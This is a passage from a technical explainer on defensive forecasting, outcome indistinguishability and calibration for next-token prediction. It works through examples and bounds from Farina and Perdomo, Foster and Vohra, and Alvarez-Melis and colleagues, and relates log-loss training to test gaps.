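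The faster way uses the ellipsoid method, which searches for a point in a region by repeatedly shrinking the region. Here it searches for a distribution z that would make S_t(μ)·(z − μ) positive for every forecast μ. No such z exists, because the expression is zero when μ equals z. Each failed attempt supplies a candidate forecast. After a number of attempts that grows only logarithmically with the required precision, the candidates together prove that the search cannot succeed. A second optimisation then finds the probability of drawing each candidate.

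### Why the error grows only as √T

The proof repeats the bit argument. At each step, the squared length of the account changes by a cross term and a square term. The expected variational inequality keeps the cross term at or below twice the tolerance. The squared length of y_t − μ_t is at most 2, reached when the forecast puts all its probability on a wrong token, so if the squared length of the feature vector is at most G, the square term is at most 2G.

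For a vocabulary, Farina and Perdomo allow a tolerance of 2G at every step, which is as large as the square term. The cross term can then contribute as much as 4G, for a total of at most 6G per step. After T steps, the account's length is at most √(6GT), or about 2.45·√(GT). An exact solution at every step would reduce this to 1.41·√(GT), so solving step 3 more precisely improves only the constant.

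The choice of method matters much more for the running time. The table shows how the total time grows with the number of tokens T, leaving out logarithms and factors polynomial in the vocabulary size. A kernel is a function that computes the dot product of two feature vectors without writing them out. Using one allows the tests to have infinitely many features, but the algorithm has to go back over all the earlier steps.

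| Method for step 3 | Features written out as a list | Features available only through a kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | T³ | T⁶ |
| Ellipsoid | T | T² |

Doubling the length of the text doubles the total time in the best case and multiplies it by 64 in the worst. The omitted vocabulary factors would add substantially to the running time with a real tokenizer.

### The guarantee for a language model

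In Farina and Perdomo's language example, the features are the numbers that a frozen model computes from the history, known as an embedding. The norm ‖h‖ of a test is the square root of the sum of all its squared weights, over every feature and every token. If G is the largest squared length of any embedding, the average gap satisfies

OIGap_T(f)/T ≤ 4·‖h‖·√(G/T)

for every test in the class and every text.

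With ‖h‖ = G = 1, the bound on the average gap is 0.01 after 160,000 tokens and 0.004 after a million. Reducing the bound by a factor of ten always takes a hundred times as much text.

The vocabulary size doesn't appear in the formula, but it can affect the bound through the test's norm. Suppose one feature is always 1 and a test uses it to give a score of 1 to each of 100 food words. The test then has 100 weights of 1 and a norm of 10, so the bound on the average gap falls to 0.01 after 16 million tokens. If a test gives every token in a vocabulary of 100,000 a score of either 1 or −1, its norm is about 316 and the same bound takes 16 billion tokens. The actual gap may be much smaller than the bound.

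The embedding also determines which tests the guarantee covers. The test for "the" after "of" belongs to the class only if some weighted sum of the embedding's entries can pick out the histories that end in "of". If the embedding has lost that information, the forecasts can be badly wrong after "of" and still pass every test in the class. Scaling down the embedding to make G smaller doesn't help, because the weights must then grow by the same factor to express the same test.

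### Tests that ignore the forecast can put everything on one token

The tests in this example depend on the history and the token but not on the forecast, so the scores S_t are the same vector s for every candidate μ. With zero tolerance, step 3 requires s·y − s·μ to be zero or less for every token y, so the average score under the forecast must be at least as large as the highest score of any token. An average can only reach the maximum if all the probability is on tokens that have the maximum score. Unless several tokens tie for that score, the exact rule therefore gives one token a probability of 1. Farina and Perdomo don't state this result, but it follows quickly from their condition.

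The score of token j is

s_j = Σ_{τ<t} (φ(x_t) · φ(x_τ)) · (1{y_τ = j} − μ_τ(j)),

where φ(x) is the embedding of a history. The first factor measures how similar an earlier history was to the present one, and the second is the amount by which the forecast for token j fell short at that step. The rule bets everything on the token with the largest past shortfall, weighted by similarity.

In this example, the text is "a b a c", the vocabulary is those three letters, and the only feature always equals 1. All scores are zero at first, so any forecast satisfies the condition, and the table starts with equal probabilities.

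| Step | Scores for a, b, c | Forecast | Revealed token | New scores for a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 each | a | 2/3, −1/3, −1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3, −1/3, −1/3 | a with probability 1 | b | −1/3, 2/3, −1/3 |
| 3 | −1/3, 2/3, −1/3 | b with probability 1 | a | 2/3, −1/3, −1/3 |
| 4 | 2/3, −1/3, −1/3 | a with probability 1 | c | −1/3, −1/3, 2/3 |

The next forecast would be "c" because, as with bits, the rule repeats the last token. Three times it gave a single token probability 1 and was wrong, yet no letter's count is off by more than 2/3, and that will remain true however long the text continues. The log loss is already infinite, because the forecasts gave zero probability to tokens that appeared.

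Better features make the rule less crude, but its forecasts stay just as extreme. With a separate feature for each possible last token, only earlier steps after the same token count towards the scores. The exact rule then forecasts whatever followed that token last time. At step 4 the history ends in "a", and "b" followed the previous "a", so the rule gives "b" a probability of 1. In ordinary English, it would forecast "the" after "of" only if "the" had followed the previous "of".

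The tolerance in the published algorithm softens this. With a constant feature of 1, the average score under the forecast may fall short of the highest score by up to 2. Equal probabilities at every step of "a b a c" would satisfy this looser condition. On "a a a a" they would satisfy it for four steps, but the forecaster would have to start favouring "a" at the fifth. So the algorithm may produce moderate forecasts for a while, depending on how someone implements step 3, but tests of this kind never require it to.

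### Tests that read the forecast require real probabilities

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer noticed the same problem in forecasting bits. They remark that when the stakes don't depend on the forecast, the forecaster "fulfils his task too well", using only 0s and 1s as forecasts. They turned to stakes that do depend on the forecast.

To see why that helps, suppose a sequence of 10,000 bits contains equally many 0s and 1s in no usable order. The last-bit rule forecasts 1 about 5,000 times and is wrong about 2,500 of those times. A test that weights each error by the forecast counts exactly these mistakes, so its gap is about 2,500. Defensive forecasting with the features (1, p) guarantees a gap of at most √2·√10,000, or about 141, on this test, so it can't be following the last-bit rule.

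These two features are enough to rule out any forecaster who is always certain and often wrong. If all the forecasts are 0 or 1, the weighted test limits the mistakes after a forecast of 1 to 141. The plain test, which compares the totals, limits the difference between the two kinds of mistake to 141, so there can be at most about 283 mistakes after a forecast of 0, and at most 424 mistakes overall in 10,000 steps. On bits that nobody can predict this well, the forecaster has to state probabilities between 0 and 1. On a sequence with an obvious pattern, forecasts of 0 and 1 can and should still pass.

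Vovk, Takemura and Shafer also tried an algorithm of this kind, called K29. For every value between 0 and 1, it has a test that selects the steps whose forecasts are close to that value. On 1,000 random bits, its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's classical rule, which forecasts (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k ones in n bits. They then added 1,000 zeros, followed by 1,000 ones. K29's forecasts fell fairly quickly when the zeros began. When the ones began, the forecasts started to rise but stayed for a while around 0.5, the level that had been right for the first 1,000 bits. These sequences were artificial and had no context, so the results show only that the forecasts become sensible frequencies, not that they would be informative on text.

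Farina and Perdomo give an example for a vocabulary in which the features include both the history and the full list of forecast probabilities. The scores in step 3 then depend on the candidate forecast, so the argument for putting all the probability on one token no longer applies. This dependence is also why the algorithm needs to choose randomly among forecasts.

### Summing the errors over every forecast is much harder

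Letting tests read the forecast is still weaker than requiring full calibration, whose error is the sum of the absolute errors of all the groups of steps that share a forecast. Fishelson and Mohri (2026) observe in *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights* that this sum equals the largest gap that any bounded linear test can find by reading the forecast. Such a test can score the tokens completely differently for each forecast, however similar the forecasts are. Defensive Generation gives no useful bound for the most irregular of these tests, because their norms can be enormous.

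An ordinary language model would score very poorly by this standard, even if it output the true probabilities. It almost never outputs exactly the same distribution over 100,000 tokens twice, so nearly every group contains a single step. The error of that step, summed over the vocabulary, is 2·(1 − μ_t(y_t)). If the revealed tokens had an average probability of 0.3, the average error would be 1.4 out of a possible 2.

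The algorithms that achieve full calibration are designed to reuse their forecasts. The algorithm in Peng's *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (2025) runs a collection of simple forecasters and picks one at random at each step. Each forecaster's forecast is the outcome frequencies over a recent stretch of steps, which it updates only occasionally. Fishelson and Mohri's algorithm stores a weighted average of past outcomes at every step, with weights in the proportions 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on, starting from the most recent outcome. For its forecast, it picks one of the stored averages at random, with probabilities in the same proportions.

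The papers prove that the following numbers of steps are enough to reach an average error of ε with a vocabulary of d tokens. The older approach is included for comparison. O(…) hides a constant factor, and Õ(…) also hides logarithmic factors.

| Standard and algorithm | Steps that suffice |
|---|---|
| Full calibration, older methods | (1/ε)^O(d) |
| Full calibration, Peng | d^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Full calibration, Fishelson and Mohri | d^O(1/ε) |
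| Indistinguishability for tests of fixed norm, Farina and Perdomo | O(1/ε²) |

With d = 100,000 and ε = 0.1, Fishelson and Mohri's expression would be 10^50 if the hidden constant were one, while Farina and Perdomo's bound for tests with ‖h‖ = G = 1 is 1,600.

Better algorithms can close only part of this difference. Peng proves that full calibration takes at least d^(log 1/ε) steps, up to constants and smaller factors in the exponent, unless ε is extremely small, so no upper bound can be polynomial in both d and 1/ε. *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (Fishelson, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) proves that for every text length up to exp(c·min{d^(1/14), ε^(−1/6)}), where c is a small constant, some way of generating the tokens forces an average error of at least ε on every algorithm. If the vocabulary is large enough, the number of steps must therefore grow exponentially in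 a power of 1/ε. Farina and Perdomo describe the known lower bound as d raised to a power of 1/ε. The upper bounds have that form, but the lower bounds proved in these two papers are somewhat weaker.

Even the proved bounds describe what happens as the vocabulary grows without limit, and little follows from them about a vocabulary of realistic size. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, d^(1/14) is only about 2.3, so the result of Fishelson and colleagues covers only texts of fewer than ten tokens, however small ε is. Peng's bound depends on unspecified constants. So nobody has proved that full calibration over a real vocabulary would take an astronomical amount of text, although the guarantees for all known algorithms require that much.

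## Can a forecaster pass the tests and still know little about the text?

A forecaster can pass the tests and still know little about the text if the tests miss the patterns that make the text predictable. For example, a forecaster that always uses each token's overall frequency as its probability passes every test that only counts single tokens, but its forecasts would be the same if someone shuffled the text.

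### A predictable sequence that passes for coin tosses

A forecaster that gives 1 a probability of ½ at every step of the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … has no gap on the frequency test, because half the bits are 1s. It is also calibrated, because ½ is the only probability it states. Its log loss is ln 2, or 0.693 nats per bit, while a forecaster that noticed the pattern could bring the loss close to zero.

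A test that scores 1 when the previous bit was 0 and the current bit is 1 exposes the problem. On the real sequence, this happens at half of all steps. Under the forecasts, a 1 should follow only half of the 0s, which is a quarter of all steps. The average gap is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, and it does not shrink as the sequence gets longer.

The same test does not help on some other sequences. In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) give the example of 0, 0, 1, 1 repeated forever. Always forecasting ½ passes the frequency test on this sequence, even when the odd and even steps are tested separately. It also passes the test for 0 followed by 1, because a 1 follows exactly half of the 0s. A test must use the previous two bits to detect that 1 always follows 0, 0.

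That test can also miss longer patterns. In the repeating sequence 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, each pair of bits is followed by 0 and 1 equally often, but the last three bits determine the next one. For any number k, there is a repeating sequence (a de Bruijn sequence) on which the constant forecast of ½ passes every test that reads only the last k bits, although the last k + 1 bits are enough to predict the next bit perfectly.

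The last-bit rule from the previous section fails in the opposite way. It too passes the frequency test here, but it is always wrong after the first step and has infinite log loss.

### Sorting the steps and labelling them

*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) divides forecasting into two tasks: sorting the steps into bins, one for each forecast used, and labeling each bin with a probability. Calibration measures only whether each label matches the frequency of 1s in its bin. The constant forecaster puts every step in one bin and labels it correctly. On 0, 1, 0, 1, …, the last-bit rule separates the 0s from the 1s perfectly, but it labels the bin of 0s with probability 1 and the bin of 1s with probability 0.

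Log loss splits exactly into a part for each task. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibeating Made Simple*, write the split in a form that, averaged over T steps, is

log loss = Σ_p (n_p/T) · H(ρ_p) + Σ_p (n_p/T) · KL(ρ_p‖p).

Here n_p is the number of steps with forecast p, and ρ_p gives the observed token frequencies at those steps. The entropy H(ρ) = −Σ_y ρ(y) ln ρ(y) is the lowest log loss that any single forecast could have achieved on a bin with token frequencies ρ. The first sum is the refinement score, which is high when the bins contain a mix of tokens, and the second is the calibration error.

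The table applies the split to the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … and omits the first step of the last-bit rule. The cautious forecaster, an example from Foster and Hart, sorts perfectly but understates what they know.

| Forecaster | Probability of 1 when 0 comes next | Probability of 1 when 1 comes next | Refinement score | Calibration error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
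| Cautious | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| Last bit | 1 | 0 | 0 | infinite | infinite |
| Perfect | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who sees only the forecasts and outcomes can correct miscalibrated forecasts. Foster and Hart replace each forecast with the outcome frequencies from its bin, the earlier steps that had the same forecast. For log loss, they start each bin with one imaginary observation spread evenly over the outcomes, so that no probability is zero. If the last-bit rule forecast 1 a hundred times and a 0 followed each time, the corrected forecast gives 0 a probability of 100.5/101, or about 0.995. The same correction leaves the constant forecaster near ½, because its single bin holds no information about the order of the bits. Foster and Hart conclude that calibration alone is a poor test of expertise. They recommend the Brier score, the average squared error of the forecasts,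 which splits the same way log loss does.

The refinement score also reflects knowledge about text. In the earlier example of 1,000 tokens, "the" appears 60 times, including 12 of the 40 times that the preceding token is "of". If we score only whether the next token is "the", a forecaster who always says 0.06 is calibrated, and so is one who says 0.30 after "of" and 0.05 elsewhere. Their log losses are 0.227 and 0.215, so knowing how often "the" follows "of" lowers the loss by 0.012 nats per token.

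The split is much less useful for complete next-token distributions. Because a language model almost never repeats a forecast exactly, nearly every bin has zero entropy, and almost all of the log loss counts as calibration error. We can avoid this by grouping the steps more coarsely, for example by the rounded probability of one token, but then the split is no longer exact.

### What the theorems about ignorant forecasters assume

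In 1982, Dawid proved that a forecaster whose forecasts all come from one probability model should expect to be calibrated in the long run. This expectation is the forecaster's own, so it assumes that the model is right. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that no such model is calibrated on every sequence. In his example, the chance of rain depends on the forecast and always differs from it. A forecast of 0.3, for instance, makes the chance 0.8, so it rains on about 80% of the days marked 30%. This is possible only because the forecaster follows a fixed rule, so each forecast can be worked out in advance.

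Foster and Vohra (1998), however, proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who may randomise can be calibrated on any sequence without knowing anything about its source. Each bit may depend on the past but not on the current random draw. Their 2011 survey explains the result as a game between the forecaster and Nature, which generates the bits. If Nature had to announce its method first, the forecaster could compute the true probability of the next bit, round it to a grid and be calibrated up to a small error. The minimax theorem, a standard result about games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, implies that a player who can randomise does no worse by going first. The forecaster therefore has a random strategy that does as well without the announcement.

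In 2003, Sandroni extended the argument from calibration to a very large class of tests. As Foster and Vohra state his theorem in the survey, it covers any test that reaches a verdict after a fixed number of steps and that, with probability at least 1 − ε, passes a forecaster who gives the true probabilities, whatever the source. For any such test, some randomised strategy passes with at least that probability on every sequence. The forecaster has to know the test, and the theorem doesn't limit how much computation the strategy may need.

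Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, dropped the assumption that the outcomes have a probability distribution. They used the previous section's betting game without requiring the stakes to be continuous. A forecaster who randomises can still almost surely stop the gambler from becoming infinitely rich. The gambler can divide the starting money among several strategies, so one forecaster can pass a whole list of tests.

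To catch an ignorant forecaster, a tester needs information or assumptions that these theorems exclude. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, require the expert to hand over a complete theory before any data appear, including forecasts for sequences that never occur. Their test passes the true theory with probability one, but for any random method of choosing a theory, there are sequences on which the chosen theory is certain to fail. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A prequential test for exchangeable theories*, use only the record but assume that the source is exchangeable, meaning that reordering the outcomes doesn't change their probability.

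| Result | What the forecaster may do | Tests | Can ignorance pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakes | Follow a fixed rule | Calibration | Not on every sequence |
| Foster and Vohra | Randomise, unseen by Nature | Calibration | Yes |
| Sandroni's theorem | Randomise, knowing the test | Any test that gives a verdict in a fixed time and rarely fails the truth | Yes |
| Vovk and Shafer | Randomise, knowing each bet in advance | Any betting strategy | Yes |
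| Olszewski and Sandroni | Choose a complete theory at random | Tests that may use forecasts for unrealised sequences | Not for some tests |
| Sandroni and Shmaya | Forecast an exchangeable source | Tests of the record | Not for some tests |

Neither escape helps much with text. Text isn't exchangeable, because word order matters. A language model with frozen weights does amount to a complete theory, since anyone can get a forecast from it after any history. But Olszewski and Sandroni note that, for any finite list of possible sources, an ignorant expert can still arrange to pass their test with probability close to one, and they don't claim that the test would probably catch such an expert.

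Limits on computing power are more promising. Foster and Vohra's survey describes a test by Fortnow and Vohra for sequences that list a number and then its factors. The test fails a forecaster that gave the correct factors a low probability. Checking the factors is quick, but a forecaster can be sure of passing only if it can find them, and nobody knew an efficient way to do that at the time. An ignorant forecaster may therefore need far more computing power than the test.

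### Ignorant at the start, informed later

In these results, ignorance means not knowing the source in advance. The forecaster still sees every past outcome, and passing enough tests can force it to use them. Suppose a forecaster predicts the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … with an average gap of at most 0.01 on the test for 0 followed by 1. Over T steps, the probabilities it gives to 1 after a 0 fall short of certainty by at most 0.01T in total. There are T/2 such steps, so those probabilities average at least 0.98, whatever the forecaster knew at the start.

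Foster and Vohra describe a result by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra that goes much further. It concerns tests that check calibration on the steps picked out by a selection rule. A randomised forecaster can eventually pass every such test whose rule a computer program can carry out. If the sequence follows a simple rule, the constant forecaster fails at least one of these tests. However, the guarantee is about the long run and sets no limit on how long the forecasts may take to catch up with a particular pattern.

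In *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, Dawid (1985) proved that any two sequences of forecasts that meet his calibration criterion must agree in the long run, relative to the information they use. To see why this is plausible, suppose one forecaster's probability of rain is at least 0.1 higher than another's on many days. If a test selects those days, the average forecasts differ by at least 0.1, so the observed frequency can't match both. But the test must be able to select the days when the forecasters disagree. On the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, …, the constant forecaster fails any test that selects the steps where a better forecaster predicts 1.

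### One set of forecasts for many losses

Tests built around rival forecasters give a general answer to the worry that forecasts may be uninformative. In *From Fairness to Infinity*, Dwork and colleagues use these tests to obtain omniprediction. An omnipredictor makes one set of forecasts that is useful for many purposes. For each loss in some collection, a simple rule that needs no further training turns the forecasts into actions that do nearly as well as those chosen by the best rule in a benchmark class.

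Suppose a phone keyboard suggests the next word, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong suggestion and none for a right one. It should suggest the most probable word. If it may also suggest nothing, with a penalty of 0.3, it should suggest that word only when its probability is at least 0.7. The designers can use the same forecasts in both cases.

Let ℓ(a, y) be the loss from action a when the next token is y. Let a(μ) be the action with the lowest expected loss if the forecast μ is right, and let c be a rival rule that chooses action c(x) based on the history x. The argument has three steps.

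1. If the forecaster passes the test with scores ℓ(a(μ_t), y), the real cost of following the forecasts is close to the cost the forecasts imply.
2. According to the forecasts, a(μ_t) costs no more on average than c(x_t), because a(μ_t) is the best action at every step.
3. If the forecaster passes the test with scores ℓ(c(x_t), y), the cost that the forecasts imply for the rival is close to the rival's real cost.

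Putting the steps together,

Σ_t ℓ(a(μ_t), y_t) ≤ Σ_t ℓ(c(x_t), y_t) + the gaps on the two tests.

(If the forecaster randomises, the left side is an expected loss.) For every loss, the class must therefore contain one test that depends on the forecast, and one test for each rival that depends only on the history. Farina and Perdomo hope that their efficient algorithm will make omniprediction practical for outcomes richer than yes or no.

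On 0, 1, 0, 1, …, the rival rule "guess the opposite of the last bit" makes no mistakes after the first step. The constant forecaster implies that this rival should be wrong half the time, so its average gap on the rival's test is 0.5. It passes the frequency test only because that test includes no strong rival. The last-bit rule, by contrast, is so bad because it implies that its own guesses never fail, when they almost always do. A test of its own mistakes would show this.

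### Log loss needs a floor

With log loss, the action is the forecast μ_t itself, and the rival is another forecaster, with forecasts q_t. A single test can replace both, giving each token y the score ln(μ_t(y)/q_t(y)). If the tokens came from μ_t, the expected score would be KL(μ_t‖q_t), which is never negative. The average score on the revealed tokens is the rival's average log loss minus the forecaster's. If this average is within δ of the average expected score, the forecaster's average log loss can exceed the rival's by at most δ.

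Suppose the sequence is 0, 1, 0, 1, … and the rival gives the correct next bit a probability of 0.99. The constant forecaster's actual average score is ln(0.5/0.99), or −0.68, while its forecasts imply an average of 1.61. This gap of about 2.3 is easy to detect.

Log loss has no upper limit, and guarantees that depend on the size of the scores are useless when a score can be infinite. For this reason, Chen and colleagues, like Foster and Hart, keep forecasts away from zero. One way is to scale every forecast by 0.99 and spread the remaining 1% of probability equally over all tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000, no probability is then below one in ten million, so the log loss at a single step is at most about 16.1 nats. The change adds at most about 0.01 nats to the log loss at each step.

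With the same floor under the rival, the error the test measures at one step is at most about 32.2. Farina and Perdomo's more detailed bound depends on these errors and not directly on the vocabulary size. If their algorithm used only this test and solved each step exactly, the average gap after T tokens would be at most 32.2/√T, which falls to 0.01 after about ten million tokens.

The method is more useful when a class of tests covers many rivals at once, because anyone who already has one good rival could use its forecasts directly. Farina and Perdomo's language example uses such a class. Its tests are weighted sums of the numbers in a frozen embedding. If a language model is built by adding one trainable output layer to that embedding, the logarithm of the probability it gives a token is also a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, minus a normalising term that is the same for every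 token. That term has no effect on the gap, because the real token and the sampled one both receive it. The class therefore contains the rival test for every model of this kind.

The missing test checks the forecaster's own log loss, so it must take the forecast as an input. Without it, a forecaster can put all its probability on one token and still pass. Adding this test and the floor would force the forecaster to do nearly as well as the best such output layer, even one fitted after the whole text is known. The guarantee is weaker for output layers with very large weights, because their tests have large norms.

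The embedding therefore determines how much information about the text the forecaster must use to pass the tests. If the embedding records only the last word, the forecaster must predict about as well as a table of which words follow which. It could pass every test without identifying which character is speaking. With an embedding from a large Transformer, the forecaster must use much more information, but most of the knowledge of language then comes from the training that produced the embedding.

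## How much of this does ordinary log-loss training already deliver?

If all text, old and new, comes from one fixed source, ordinary training delivers a large part of what outcome indistinguishability requires. On the training text, a fully trained output layer passes every linear test of the features it uses, with a gap of exactly zero. On new text, and for other kinds of test, the result depends on how many of the available log-loss improvements the training has made.

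### The gradient of log loss is a table of test gaps

In a typical language model, most of the network turns the history into a list of features, Φ(x_t), and an output layer turns the features into a forecast. The output layer has a weight W_ij for each feature i and token j. It gives token j a score z_j = Σ_i W_ij·Φ_i(x_t), known as a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

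μ_t(j) = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k).

The log loss at this step is ln Σ_k exp(z_k) minus the logit of the revealed token. If z_j increases slightly, the first term grows at the rate μ_t(j). The second grows at the rate 1 if j is the revealed token, and otherwise stays the same. Since z_j changes with W_ij at the rate Φ_i(x_t), the derivative of the loss with respect to W_ij is

Φ_i(x_t) · (μ_t(j) − 1{y_t = j}).

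At a stationary point, these derivatives add up to zero over the training text for every weight, so

Σ_t Φ_i(x_t) · (1{y_t = j} − μ_t(j)) = 0 for every feature i and token j.

The left side is one of the running totals that Defensive Generation tracks. Every test in Farina and Perdomo's language example is a weighted sum of these totals, so the trained layer has no gap on any of them. Their algorithm keeps the totals small as the text arrives, whereas training brings them to zero afterwards by revising the forecasts.

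In the earlier example of 1,000 tokens, a forecaster gave "the" a probability of 0.06 after each "of", and the gap was 9.6. If one feature is 1 after "of" and 0 elsewhere, the derivative of the total log loss with respect to the weight from that feature to "the" is −9.6. Gradient descent therefore raises the weight, and stops changing it only when the forecasts for "the" after "of" average 0.30.

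In *Why GANs are overkill for NLP*, Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022) state the same identity for all log-linear models, which include softmax layers, and describe it as well known. They add that the loss is convex in the weights. Any stationary point is therefore a global minimum, and no other output layer on the same features achieves a lower loss on the training text.

One of the tests uses the layer's own weights, so each token's score is its logit. A logit equals ln μ_t(j) plus a term that is the same for every token and cancels in the gap. A gap of zero means the average log loss on the training text equals the average entropy of the forecasts, which is the loss expected if each token were drawn from its forecast. Farina and Perdomo's class lacks this test of a forecaster's own log loss. A trained softmax layer passes it because its logits are weighted sums of the features.

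### What the identity assumes

Training usually stops before the derivatives reach zero, and sometimes no stationary point exists. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that if some output layer could give the revealed token the highest logit at every training step, gradient descent drives the loss towards zero while the weights grow without limit. The gaps still shrink to zero, but only because the model becomes certain of every training token. This can happen when a model with many features trains on a small text, and it doesn't imply that the gaps will be small on new text.

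Weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, also changes the result. If the penalty added to the average loss is (λ/2)·Σ W_ij², the average gap for feature i and token j at a stationary point is λ·|W_ij| instead of zero. With λ = 0.001 and a weight of 3, the gap is 0.003. Some models also reuse the output weights to represent input tokens, which adds another term to the derivative.

The identity applies only to the training text, and a model that has memorised that text may fail the same tests on new text. This is less of a problem for large language models because most are trained on their text only about once. But the weights keep changing during that pass, so the final model's forecasts on the whole training text need not satisfy the identity exactly.

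Finally, as with Defensive Generation, the tests can use only what the features record.

### Using a failed test to lower the loss

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues also cover tests that aren't weighted sums of the features. A test g gives each possible next token a score between 0 and 1, with high scores for tokens that look suspicious. Its advantage b is the average expected score of tokens sampled from the forecasts, minus the average score of the revealed tokens. This is the signed average gap, and if it is negative, replacing g with 1 − g makes it positive.

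The correction is to make suspicious tokens less probable:

μ′_t(j) = μ_t(j) · exp(−b·g(x_t, j)) / Z_t,

where Z_t makes the probabilities add up to one. This lowers the log loss by at least b²/2 per token. An advantage of 0.1 is therefore worth at least 0.005 nats.

The proof starts from the fall in loss at step t, which is −b·g(x_t, y_t) − ln Z_t. If m_t is the expected score of a sampled token, the average fall is b times the advantage, or b², minus the average of b·m_t + ln Z_t. That average is at most b²/2, because ln Z ≤ Z − 1 and e^(−r) ≤ 1 − r + r²/2 for r ≥ 0.

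For the error after "of", the test scores a token 1 if the previous word is "of" and the token is not "the", and 0 otherwise. The sampled tokens score 0.0376 on average and the revealed tokens 0.028, so the advantage is 0.0096 and the guaranteed reduction in log loss is only 0.000046 nats. The possible reduction is much larger, because the lemma uses the advantage as the exponent, which is far too small here.

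| Exponent | New forecast for "the" after "of" | Reduction in log loss per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0096 | 0.0605 | 0.00009 |
| 0.24 | 0.075 | 0.0022 |
| 1.90 | 0.30 | 0.0111 |

The second row uses the error within the context as the exponent, and the third uses the best exponent. Fixing an error in a rare context can therefore reduce log loss much more than the average gap suggests.

Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, also improves the general bound. It bounds the amount subtracted in the proof by a²/8 for any exponent a. Choosing a = 4b then guarantees a reduction of 2b², four times the earlier guarantee. For an advantage of b = 0.1, the reduction is at least 0.02 nats.

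### From lower loss back to a test

The converse also holds. Suppose a rival's log loss is lower by Δ, and the two forecasters' probabilities for a token never differ by more than a factor of C. Then the test with scores

g = ln(C·μ_t(j)/q_t(j)) / (2 ln C),

where q_t is the rival's forecast, has an advantage of at least Δ/(2 ln C). This is the rival test from the discussion of log loss, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If Δ = 0.05 and C = 100, the advantage is at least 0.0054. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues prove the result for whole samples, and the same argument works one token at a time.

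They turn the first lemma into an algorithm, which starts with any language model and repeats two steps:

1. Search for a test with an advantage of at least ε, and stop if the search finds none.
2. Use the test to correct the forecasts, and return to step 1.

Each round lowers the loss by at least ε²/2 per token, and log loss can't fall below zero. A model that starts at 3 nats per token therefore needs at most 600 rounds for ε = 0.1 and 60,000 for ε = 0.01. The total running time is

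O( (L₀/ε²) · (T_d/N + n·T_g·(m + n)) ),

where L₀ is the starting loss summed over a sequence of N tokens, T_d is the time for one search, T_g is the time to evaluate a test on one token, n is the vocabulary size and m is the number of training sequences. The n² term comes from scoring and renormalising the whole vocabulary, and it is already 10^10 for 100,000 tokens. The final model also has to evaluate every test it has absorbed each time it makes a forecast. The guarantee applies to the training sample, and only to tests that the search can find.

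The paper was about generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator against a second network that learns to distinguish its output from real data. If a test that detects the generator's output also shows how to lower the generator's log loss, it is simpler to minimise log loss directly. In a neural network, incorporating such a test gives the softmax layer one more feature, so Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest that people might as well train a larger model from the start.

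### When the model can't express the correction

This argument fails if the corrected forecasts fall outside the family of models under consideration. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues illustrate this with human ages. Suppose a model must spread its probability evenly over the ages 0 to m, and training can choose only m. The oldest living person was 119 when they wrote, so any m below 119 gives that person's age zero probability and makes the log loss infinite. Log loss is therefore lowest at m = 119, even though a smaller m would produce more realistic samples. With m = 119, the model gives a probability of about 17% to ages of 100 and above, which a simple test would detect as too high.

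The correction would make ages above 100 less probable, and no uniform distribution from 0 to m can do that. In the geometric family, where the probability of age n is proportional to exp(−θn), the derivative of the loss with respect to θ is the difference between the population's mean age and the model's. Minimising log loss therefore makes the two means equal.

A model that matches the mean can still fail other tests. If the mean age is 33, the geometric model assigns about 5% probability to ages of 100 and above, which is far too much. Adding a feature that is 1 for those ages and 0 for the rest would fix that error too. Training on log loss thus makes the model pass the tests that correspond to its features.

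### How large a gap a small excess loss can hide

Suppose the next token really comes from a distribution q_t, so that the model's excess loss is the average KL divergence from q_t to its forecast μ_t. Pinsker's inequality limits the gap on any test with scores between 0 and 1:

average gap ≤ √(excess loss / 2).

Cao and Vempala (2025) derive this for language models in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*. They also derive a version for tests that examine several generated tokens at once.

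| Excess log loss, in nats per token | Largest possible average gap |
|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.01 |
| 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.08 | 0.20 |

Gaps this large are possible. If a token appears half the time and the forecast always gives it a probability of 0.55, the gap is 0.05 and the excess loss is about 0.005 nats. For a model with a log loss of 2 nats, that is 0.25% of the loss.

A larger error in a rare context can produce the same excess loss. Suppose the forecasts are perfect at 99% of the steps, and at the other 1% a token that appears half the time gets a probability of 0.1. The error at those steps is 0.4, but the excess loss averaged over the whole text is again about 0.005 nats.

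Pinsker's inequality is of limited use for certifying that the gap is small, because nobody knows the excess loss on ordinary text. A better model gives a lower bound on it. If that model's expected log loss is 0.02 nats lower, the excess is at least 0.02, so the inequality can't guarantee an average gap below 0.10. The inequality also works in only one direction, as Alvarez-Melis and colleagues point out, so a large excess loss doesn't imply a large gap. For example, a forecast that gives zero probability to a one-in-a-million token has an infinite excess loss but a tiny gap.

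### If no simple correction helps, the model is calibrated

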